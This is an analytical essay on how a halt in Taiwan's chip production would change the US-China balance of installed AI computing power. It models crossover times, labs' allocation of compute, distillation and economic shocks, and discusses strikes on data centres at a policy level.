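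Agents often read far more, such as a large collection of program files. Epoch AI estimates that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token inputs, but only 500 million with 128,000-token inputs. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations fill up the high-bandwidth memory, so operators must move some of the stored data to slower memory.

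H100e leaves out memory and communication between chips, so Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index that combines them with the count of operations. By this index, the agent capacity of the world's fleet grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. The average H100e in the fleet could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

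That improvement came from newer chips, so it would end with a halt. The improvement also makes fleets harder to compare. A Blackwell has about 3.2 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth per H100e, close to the H100's 3.35. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has 8, because its arithmetic is slow relative to its memory. H100e therefore understates how fast a 950DT can generate tokens, although Huawei makes few of these chips and its software wastes more of their capacity.

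Owners of existing chips could still get more out of them. Epoch AI compared its calculations with real tests and found that chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. Perfect software would multiply output by 1.5 to 3.3, roughly one year's normal progress. After that, gains would have to come from better models or from techniques that avoid memory reads. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this multiplies total output by 1.6 to 2, but most providers probably use it already.

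doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes a gain of the same size. The company's automated optimiser, Maxwell, rewrote the software that runs a DeepSeek model on B200s, an earlier version of Blackwell. Peak output was three times that of vLLM, a popular free program, and exceeded every comparable published result for the newer GB300. doubleAI sells Maxwell and tested one model, and the largest labs have probably made some of these improvements in their own software.

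### Experiments, final training runs and users

A lab divides its chips among experiments, final training runs for the models it releases, and serving users. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion of its roughly $7 billion computing budget on research and training in 2024. Most of that $5 billion went to experiments and other research. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2025 has the budget split about evenly between serving users and research and training combined.

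OpenAI could achieve this without taking chips from its researchers because its computing power grew from about 390,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. If it divided its chips in the same proportions as its budget, the computing power for research and training tripled while that for serving grew more than sevenfold. During a halt in chip production, a lab could expand either use only by shrinking the other.

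Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power and uses half to serve users. How it divides the other half is a guess based on OpenAI's pattern in 2024.

| Choice | Serving | Experiments | Final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal division | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Serve half as much, do more research | 25 | 70 | 5 |
| Serve half as much, train one very large model | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Serving efficiency triples, same amount served | 17 | 78 | 5 |

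A lab that trained one very large model would put ten times as many chips into the final run. OpenAI, whose computing power has been growing fourfold a year, would normally wait about 20 months for such an increase. A lab could do this only once, and some chips installed for serving models lack the fast links that a large training run needs.

The main obstacle to moving chips from serving users to research is money. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips partly with revenue from users, so cutting service in half could leave them short unless they doubled their prices. They might well be able to do that in a shortage, at least for business customers. Google and Meta could fund research from advertising. A government that wanted a lab to put research first would probably have to cover the lost income.

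The last row of the table is the least painful choice, but demand for tokens is already growing faster than supply. Customers would want the capacity that better software freed, and a lab would have to turn them away to give that capacity to researchers.

### Do software gains spread to rivals?

Labs that are behind benefit when improvements spread. Any lab can learn from a published paper which method worked, and when a model's weights are open, rivals can also download the finished model. Most research computing goes to experiments, so a lab that already knows the result can skip much of that computing.

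Labs can also train a model on a rival's answers, a method called distillation. American labs accuse Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on the Chinese site Ifeng, reports the reply of Moonshot, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models. Moonshot attributes the leap in its K3 model to its own work on architecture, including a new way of handling long inputs. 佘 adds that Moonshot released the stronger K3.1 Pro in October, after American labs had tightened their defences. That release is decent evidence that Chinese progress isn't all distillation. Distillation could still have contributed a lot, because Moonshot could have collected answers earlier and nobody outside the labs knows how well the defences work.

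A halt could weaken these channels. Labs short of chips would serve fewer people, so rivals would have fewer answers to copy. A government at war would press labs to stop publishing. Models already released would still be available to everyone.

Improvements that need large experiments favour the country with more chips. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and only a lab with a big cluster can test it at that scale. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Nathan Lambert expects that closed labs may pull ahead by continually training models on user feedback. This requires many users and enough chips to serve them.

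Whether skilled researchers can make up for missing chips is harder to settle. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity between researchers and chips is well above 1, a lab can easily replace one with the other. If it is near zero, the lab needs them in fixed proportions, and extra researchers without extra chips achieve almost nothing.

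Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It is about 2.6 in their baseline version, which counts all research computing. It is about zero in their other version, which counts how many experiments near the size of the largest current models a lab can run. Four companies provide too little data to choose between the two estimates.

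A halt would make the pessimistic result slightly less severe. Normally the largest models keep growing, so a fixed number of chips can run fewer full-size experiments each year. If nobody could train much larger models, the number of full-size experiments a lab could run would fall only as fast as its chips failed.

Since 2024, AI systems have started doing some of the research themselves. In Maxwell's work, labour replaced hardware, because an optimiser can test faster serving software on a few machines. There is less evidence about research as a whole. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, but not how much faster they make discoveries. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. Epoch AI mentions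 AI's contribution to research as a possible cause but cautions that this is one data point.

AI systems that do research also need chips. If coding agents used 1% of a lab's chips and their use doubled every month, they would need all of the lab's chips in less than seven months. After a halt, the country with more chips could also run more AI researchers, so AI-run research is more likely than human research to preserve a hardware lead.

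### A large lead in chips and a short lead in models

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, yet its best models are only months ahead. The usual comparison is between closed models, which are mostly American, and open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind, although Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips.

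The lag depends on the test:

| Test | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General benchmarks, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's capabilities index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking and other cyber skills, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Benchmarks with unpublished questions | 8 to 10 months |

The last row comes from *How far behind are open models?*, which found a lag of only four to six months on public benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Lambert also finds closed models more robust than open ones with similar scores, according to a summary by 4o4-ai. All these comparisons leave out models that labs use internally before release. The true American lead could therefore be closer to nine months than three.

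Even nine months looks short next to a ratio of seven to one, but effective compute normally grows so fast that a large ratio amounts to little time. If both countries have the same software and the follower has a seventh of the hardware, the lag is:

**lag in years = ln 7 ÷ ln (yearly growth of effective compute)**

| Situation | Yearly growth of effective compute | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Normal: hardware grows 2.5-fold, efficiency 3-fold | 7.5-fold | 12 months |
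| Halt: hardware shrinks 5%, efficiency grows 3-fold | 2.9-fold | 22 months |
| Halt: hardware shrinks 5%, efficiency grows 1.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 5.5 years |

The measured lags are shorter than 12 months for several reasons. American labs use about half of their chips to serve users, run experiments whose results others can copy, and split the country's chips among at least five competitors. A Chinese lab can use a large share of a smaller stock of chips for one model.

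In a halt, the same ratio of chips would mean a longer lag, because a follower would need more time to reach the leader's current level. The table leaves out copying and China's own production, both of which would shorten the lag. If American labs stopped publishing and restricted access to their models, China would lose much of the benefit of copying just when its hardware deficit became harder to make up.

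The lag in model quality also does not measure how many copies of a model each country can run. If a Chinese lab matched the best American model tomorrow, the United States could still run roughly seven agents for every one China could run.

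## How long a lead in installed chips would last

Seven American agents for every Chinese one is the ratio on the day a halt begins. From then on, a single equation tracks the stock of either country:

**S(t) = S₀·e^(−dt) + f/(g + d) · (e^(gt) − e^(−dt))**

S(t) is the country's installed stock t years after the halt, and S₀ is its stock on the first day. The other letters are yearly rates:

- d is the retirement rate. Chips fail all year round, so d = 0.1 removes 9.5% of a fleet in a year, slightly less than 10%.
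- f is the supply of new chips per year at the start of the halt.
- g is the growth of that supply. It is 0 if a country's output stays constant and 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) if output doubles every year.

The first term, S₀·e^(−dt), is what remains of the original fleet. The second is the chips delivered since the halt, minus those that have failed. If output is constant, the second term cannot exceed f/d, because at that size a fleet loses chips as fast as it gains them. A country that adds 2 units a year and loses them at a rate of d = 0.1 cannot have more than 20 units of new chips in service.

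In this example, the world's stock starts at 100. The United States has 72 and gets no new chips, while China has 10 and adds 2 a year. At d = 0.1, the United States has 44 after five years and China has 14. The US lead has shrunk from about 7:1 to 3:1, but China is still far from overtaking.

The crossover time is the point at which the two stocks are equal. If the leader gets no new chips and both countries have the same retirement rate, the equation simplifies to:

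**crossover time = ln(1 + gap × (g + d) ÷ f) ÷ (g + d)**

The gap is the initial difference, which is 62 here. With constant Chinese output and d = 0.1, the crossover time is ln(1 + 62 × 0.1 ÷ 2) ÷ 0.1, or about 14 years.

| Retirement rate | China adds 2 a year | China starts at 2 a year and doubles its output every year |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.1 | 14.1 years | 4.1 years |
| d = 0.3 | 7.8 years | 3.5 years |

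Faster wear helps the country that still has factories, because the larger fleet loses more chips. But at d = 0.3 and constant output, the two countries meet at 7 units each, so China would take the lead with fewer than the 10 units it started with.

Growth in Chinese output shortens the wait much more than wear does. But for the crossover to come at 4.1 years, Chinese factories would have to be producing 17 times as much by then as at the start.

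A memory shortage in China would delay the crossover in all four cases. If it halved Chinese output, the crossover would come after about 20 or 10 years with constant output and after 4.9 or 4.2 years with output that doubles every year. When output doubles every year, starting at half the level adds less than a year.

### The three cases with current figures

With 50 million H100e in the world, the United States has about 36 million and China about 5 million. The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. It uses the rough estimates of surviving production in Arizona, South Korea and China. In case A, 5% of each country's installed chips are retired each year, and in case B, between 5% and 15% are.

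| Case | New American chips (H100e) | New Chinese chips (H100e) | American lead after five years | China overtakes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: only Taiwan stops | 2 million in 2027, 4 million in 2028, then 11 million a year | 1.1 million in 2027, then 1.7 million a year | about 6 to 1 | never |
| B: Korea and shipping disrupted too, Chinese output constant | none | 0.6 to 1.1 million a year | between 3 and 4 to 1 | 11 to 25 years |
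| B, with Chinese output doubling every year | none | 0.6 to 1.1 million a year at first | gone | 4 to 5 years |
| C: China's factories stop as well | none | none | 7 to 1 | never, at equal retirement rates |

In case A, the American lead would fall to about five to one by the end of 2028 and then widen again as packaging lines opened in Arizona. This assumes that American owners get everything the surviving plants make. Even if Chinese output doubled every year from 1.1 million H100e, China would take just over six years to catch up. By then its factories would be making about 35 million H100e a year, roughly what the whole world makes now.

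Case B has the widest range, mostly because of Chinese growth. Doubling Chinese output every year is ambitious but not absurd. It would bring output to about 9 million H100e in 2030, and Epoch AI's most optimistic calculation has Huawei alone making 12 to 18 million that year. But that calculation requires an 18-fold increase in the wafers China starts for HBM between the end of 2026 and 2030. In a war, Japanese and Dutch companies would stop selling the machines needed for such an expansion.

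In a more believable case of rapid growth, China installs the tools it has stockpiled, doubles its output for two years and then stays at 4.4 million H100e a year. It would overtake the United States after five to seven years if no new American chips arrived.

Better chip designs could also raise Chinese output as measured in H100e. Huawei plans to double the performance of its Ascend chips in each of the next two generations. SMIC's next process will add little density, so Epoch AI concludes that most of the gain must come from larger dies or more dies per package. As long as HBM supply limits production, this would let Huawei get more H100e from each stack of HBM. However, the H100e count would overstate the benefit for AI agents, and the larger chips would use up SMIC's spare dies faster.

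If Chinese companies failed to make HBM in volume, they could make only chips with slower memory, about 0.5 million H100e a year. If that output stayed constant, the crossover in case B would take 15 to 29 years.

In case C, the ratio changes only if the two fleets wear out at different rates. If the United States lost 15% of its chips each year and China 5%, China would overtake after about 18 years, when the United States had only about 2 million H100e left. In case B, the same difference in wear would bring the crossover forward to between 8 and 10 years.

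### Which inputs matter

The next table changes one input at a time. The base version is case B with China making 1.1 million H100e a year.

| Change | Crossover if 5% of chips fail each year | Crossover if 15% fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 years | 11 years |
| China starts with 2.5 million H100e instead of 5 million | 18 years | 11 years |
| A blockade traps 7 million American-owned H100e in Taiwan | 15 years | 9 years |
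| The halt comes nine months later and both fleets have doubled | 26 years | 14 years |
| Chinese output grows by half each year | 6 years | 5 years |

China's starting stock of 2.5 million hardly matters next to a gap of more than 30 million. That stock is about 5% of the world total, the share that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese companies when it leaves out smuggled chips.

The date of the halt matters much more. If no chips were retired, doubling both fleets would double the crossover time. Retirements reduce the increase to between a third and a half, because the larger American fleet also loses more chips.

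If the crossover is more than about six years away, the United States would probably rebuild its production first. It already has wafer plants and lacks mainly packaging and memory, so it is unlikely to go 17 years without new AI chips. Chinese output is equally unlikely to stay constant for that long, so the outcome would depend on whether Chinese growth or American reconstruction came first. The long crossover times still show how far China is from overtaking the United States at its present rate of production.

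### How much new supply the United States would need

The United States starts with more installed chips than China. China can never overtake it if the United States gets at least as many new chips as China every year and its chips wear out no faster.

At its recent share of 78%, the United States would normally receive about 28 million of the 36 million H100e delivered worldwide each year.

| American goal during a halt | New chips needed each year (H100e) | Share of normal American supply |
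|---|---|---|
| Match China's additions at its lower output | 0.6 million | 2% |
| Match China's additions at its higher output | 1.1 million | 4% |
| Keep the American fleet from shrinking at 5% retirement | 1.8 million | 6% |
| Keep the lead at seven to one if China adds 1.1 million | 7.9 million | 28% |

The percentages are low because a normal year's supply of chips equals most of the existing American fleet, so a few per cent of that supply is a large number of chips.

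These shares will rise if China's memory production improves. At 1.7 million H100e a year, China's additions would equal 6% of normal American supply.

The estimate for packaging outside Taiwan was 5% of present world output, or nearly 2 million H100e a year. That would be enough to match China's 1.1 million in case A, which is about 3% of present world output, but the margin is small. If packaging plants in South Korea and elsewhere could handle only 2% of present output, or if other countries took half of the finished chips, China would add more than the United States until the Arizona lines opened. The absolute gap would shrink somewhat faster during those years, but China would still be tens of millions of H100e behind.

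In case B, the same 4% is much harder to get. A few stockpiled memory stacks and Intel's packaging might provide some of it, but American chip plants also need supplies from China, the opponent in the war. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, reports that more than 5% of the equipment and materials American chipmakers use come from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips. An embargo on a few irreplaceable materials could stop much more than 5% of production.

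### Arguments that a halt would favour China

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that having advanced AI chips may come to define a nation's power. Many capable AI agents can do the work of a skilled labour force, so a nation's power would depend on how good its agents are and how many chips it has to run them. The paper recommends making high-end AI chips domestically to avoid the risk of depending on Taiwan.

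That reasoning raises the fear that a halt would hurt the West more and could give China a decisive advantage. American companies would lose almost all of their supply, while Chinese companies would keep most of theirs.

The fear is justified for new supply. American supply would fall from 28 million H100e a year to about 2 million in case A and nothing in case B, while China would go on making around 1 million. But the power that Hendrycks and colleagues describe comes from the chips a country already has, and the United States would still have most of the world's installed chips. For China to gain a decisive advantage, American supply would have to stay near zero for at least four years while Chinese output grew very quickly. Case B could keep American supply that low, but a war would probably cut off the machines China would need to raise its output that fast.

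Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that China now has less to lose from stopping Taiwan's chip production. For years, the chip industry was supposed to protect the island because China needed its products too, but American export controls have cut China off from the best of those chips. They also argue that the United States is unlikely to gain much independence from Taiwan before 2030. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain an insurmountable advantage in AI, they would have a reason to act before then, which could let China "catch up or pull ahead".

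Saying that China would "pull ahead" is too strong for most of the illustrated cases. If production halts at the end of 2026, China would not overtake the United States until late 2030 or 2031, even with its fastest growth in case B. The United States might have regained some supply by then, although a war that kept Korean memory off the market could delay that.

Their argument that the window is closing is stronger than they make it, because the American fleet of installed chips is growing along with the number of American factories. A halt at the end of 2025, when the world had about 20 million H100e, would have left the United States about 12 million ahead of China. If China had then made 0.6 million H100e a year and both fleets had lost 5% of their capacity a year, China would have overtaken the United States after 14 years. For a halt at the end of 2026, the same assumptions give 25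 years. Growth in China's output shortens the time it would need to catch up, but so far that growth has been slower than growth in the American fleet.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick stress that China's claim to Taiwan is mainly political. They also acknowledge that Beijing may think predictions of human-level AI are exaggerated and may prefer to use existing AI in robotics and other industries. If so, slowing American AI would be a weak reason for a war.

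In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson similarly argues that if AI gave the United States alone an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to remove TSMC. Chinese missiles could destroy the company's plants without an invasion. Thompson contrasts this with the brief US monopoly on nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union could not end by destroying one industry on a nearby island.

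Destroying the plants could still appeal to a Chinese leader, even though China would remain behind for years, because the leader would compare a halt with what would happen without one. Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia will make nearly 100 million H100e in 2028. If the United States got 78% of Nvidia's output in 2027 and 2028, its fleet would grow to roughly 150 million H100e, not counting Google's or Amazon's chips. China would have about 8 million if it relied on its own factories.

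| End of 2028 | American lead over China |
|---|---|
| No halt | about 20 to 1 |
| Halt, case A | about 5 to 1 |
| Halt, case B, constant Chinese output | about 5 to 1 |

Destroying TSMC would therefore prevent the American lead from nearly tripling in two years, but it would not put China ahead. The arithmetic supports this strongest version of Thompson's argument, but it does not show whether the gain would be worth a war.

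Thompson proposes making China depend on Taiwan for chips. He would let Nvidia sell to China, let Huawei and others order from TSMC, and ban sales of chipmaking machines to Chinese factories. This would raise China's stock before a halt (S₀) and reduce its ability to make chips afterwards (f). The United States would give up part of its lead in exchange for a lower risk that China would destroy Taiwan's chip supply.

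This remedy is doubtful because Beijing may refuse to depend on TSMC even if Washington allows it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reports that by September 2026, Chinese regulators were considering a proposal to stop Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance and other Chinese companies from using foreign chip factories, including TSMC's.

In her article, Sherry Hsiao argues that competition over AI has changed Taiwan's importance to Washington more than its importance to Beijing. The Chinese Communist Party wanted unification long before large language models existed. If Xi Jinping wanted Taiwan for its chip plants, a policy of not buying their chips would make little sense. This is a good argument against the idea that China would invade to capture TSMC, but it does not rebut Thompson, because a country that has stopped buying from TSMC would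 lose less by destroying it.

Hsiao writes that the United States depends on Taiwan for much more than wafers. Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems rely on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, and OpenAI chose TSMC to make the first chip of its own design. President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029. Hsiao doubts that Taiwanese investment in American plants will make a real difference before competition with China reaches a decisive stage, because of shortages of labour and water.

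If the decisive stage comes within about three years, however, new factories will be too late to help either the United States or China. Three years into case B, the United States would still have four to five times as many chips as China with constant Chinese output, and roughly two to three times as many with doubling. A halt would seriously threaten America's lead only in a longer contest.

### The case for a lasting American lead

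In *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, Baram Sosis suggests that the United States might keep a good part of its advantage in computing power even without Taiwan. Sosis reasons that China also depends on Taiwan for much of its computing power, and that in a conflict the United States would stop selling China chips and crack down harder on smugglers. Sosis is uncertain, and thinks the outcome depends on how quickly each country can increase its own production.

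The first reason has weakened, because China's main obstacle is now its own memory industry and no longer the supply of dies from Taiwan.

Sosis's conclusion still holds after the change. In case B with constant Chinese output, the lead falls by about half in five years and then takes many more years to disappear. Sosis is also right to emphasize production growth, because in the calculations above, switching from constant to doubling output brings the crossover forward more than any plausible change in China's starting stock.

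Apart from factory construction and wear, a settlement could also change the result. Sosis worries that Taiwan's production could become leverage in negotiations. China might blockade the island or seize some outlying territory, and to end the crisis, the United States might relax export controls or let China use technology from TSMC or ASML.

Suppose China gained a small share of Taiwan's capacity, enough to add 3.6 million H100e a year, or a tenth of the world's present output, to its own 1.1 million. If the United States got no new chips, China would overtake it in four to six years, even if Chinese supply grew no further. If a peace deal also restored American supply, China might never catch up, even with the same additional chips.

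Capturing the plants by force would be less useful. Sosis expects much of Taiwan's manufacturing to be destroyed in a full war and doubts that China could persuade TSMC's engineers to cooperate. Bloomberg Economics (2026) points out that if China controlled Taiwan's chip industry, Washington might extend its export controls to the island. The plants would then lose the foreign parts and services they need.

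### The economic shock

China has more to lose from a halt than the United States if the comparison covers the whole economy. Epoch AI estimates that, on this measure, China is 2.7 times as exposed. In the October 2026 study, Daniel Carey traced chips into the products that contain them using input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. He modelled a shock in Taiwan and a separation of the US and Chinese economies.

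The result is consistent with the United States being more dependent than China in AI. China builds a large share of the world's phones, computers and appliances and needs other countries' chips for them. The lack of a chip that costs a few dollars can stop a Chinese factory from finishing a product worth much more. The United States does less of that assembly, but its AI companies depend on a small group of very advanced chips.

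Bloomberg Economics' estimates of lost economic output point the same way.

| Change in GDP in the first year | War between the US and China | Blockade of Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| China | −11% | −8.9% |
| United States | −6.6% | −3.2% |
| World | −9.6% | −5.3% |

The model combines a shortage of chips, a loss of trade and a financial shock. It assumes that industries that use chips cut production in line with the drop in chip supply, even if they have every other part. In the blockade, where missing chips cause most of the damage, China's loss is 2.8 times America's, almost the same as Epoch AI's ratio. In the war, the ratio falls to 1.7. Bloomberg Economics assumes that China would then keep its own less advanced chips at home, which would protect its industries and worsen the shortage elsewhere.

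A war would hurt America's allies more than the United States or China. Bloomberg Economics estimates that it would cut GDP by 23% in South Korea and 14.7% in Japan, which the United States would need for memory, chemicals and machines. The estimates assume a full year of war for simplicity, though Bloomberg Economics considers a few months plausible. Its blockade estimates also assume a full year, though it expects that someone would break or lift the blockade sooner.

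The American losses could be larger than the table shows. The model leaves out a Chinese ban on critical minerals and magnets, and may underestimate a financial crash. American share prices and investment depend heavily on optimism about AI, and Bloomberg Economics warns that a crash and a slump in investment could follow the loss of Taiwan's plants. An earthquake would do some of the same damage to chip supply, but without sanctions or port closures in the region.

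### How a recession would change the crossover

A recession would not destroy installed chips, and few owners would have a reason to switch them off. In America, chip rents could fall by 90% and still cover the electricity, though not the loan used to buy the chip. If a cloud company went bankrupt, its creditors would also want the machines to keep earning money.

The greater danger is to future supply. If investors lost confidence, companies could delay the packaging plants that would let the United States rebuild its fleet. Suppose American output in case A stayed at 2 million H100e a year because nobody paid for expansion. Suppose also that the Chinese government kept funding its factories, and Chinese output grew by half each year from 1.1 million. China would then overtake the United States in installed chips after just over seven years. In the version of case A with new packaging lines,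 China never overtakes at its projected output.

China would face the same problem in a deeper recession, with an 11% loss of GDP leaving less money for memory plants. The Chinese government would probably protect their funding, because the plants are few and important to the war. The American government could do the same for packaging. The amounts needed are modest for a government that fears losing its lead, so political decisions might matter more than the size of either recession.

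Bloomberg's war estimate also casts doubt on Korean help. In that estimate, South Korea's economy shrinks by almost a quarter, and recovery would take time even after the fighting stopped. The United States could therefore remain in something like case B well after shipping resumed.

### Power failures and attacks on data centres

Chips need electricity to run, so the comparison should count only the chips each country can power. If a country can power only a share u of its chips, its usable stock is u × S(t). If the United States starts with 36 million H100e and China with 5 million, 86% of the US stock would have to be unusable before China had more computing power on the first day.

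A halt would make power shortages less likely, because utilities and cloud companies have planned power for chips that would no longer arrive. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that cloud companies had begun working on power five or six years earlier and saw chips as the bottleneck, according to Stratechery. China would have to power a growing fleet, but the increase is manageable. At Horinger's 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, 1.1 million new H100e a year would need about 2.3 gigawatts.

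War could still cause power failures. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how one state might disrupt another's AI projects, from covert interference with training runs to physical strikes on data centres. They call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which neither side dares to seek AI dominance because the other could sabotage the attempt. They also recommend building AI data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

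Attacks on installed chips would have to be very extensive to reverse the American lead. The world's largest data centres held about 12 million H100e in July 2026. If all 12 million had been American and China destroyed every one, the United States would have 24 million left, still nearly five times as many as China. If the United States then got no new chips and China made 1.1 million a year, China would overtake it after 8 to 12 years, compared with 11 to 17 without the attacks.

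Those totals understate the loss to AI development, because smaller data centres could keep serving customers but would be a poor substitute for a large training cluster. A cyberattack that stopped several big sites for months could therefore help China even if it damaged no chips.

After a halt, China's advantage would be easier to attack than America's. It would come from new production, nearly all of which depends on SMIC's plants for dies and CXMT's for memory. The United States could end this advantage with missiles or cyberattacks on a handful of sites, but China would have to disable data centres across a continent to end the American one.

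Sosis thinks the United States might well leave China's chip factories alone if the conflict was not mainly about AI, though this would be less likely if China had bombed TSMC's factories. American strikes on the mainland would also risk nuclear war. China could instead use cyberattacks against American chip plants, and the United States would probably retaliate in kind. If both countries' attacks succeeded, the result would be case C, with the United States still ahead.
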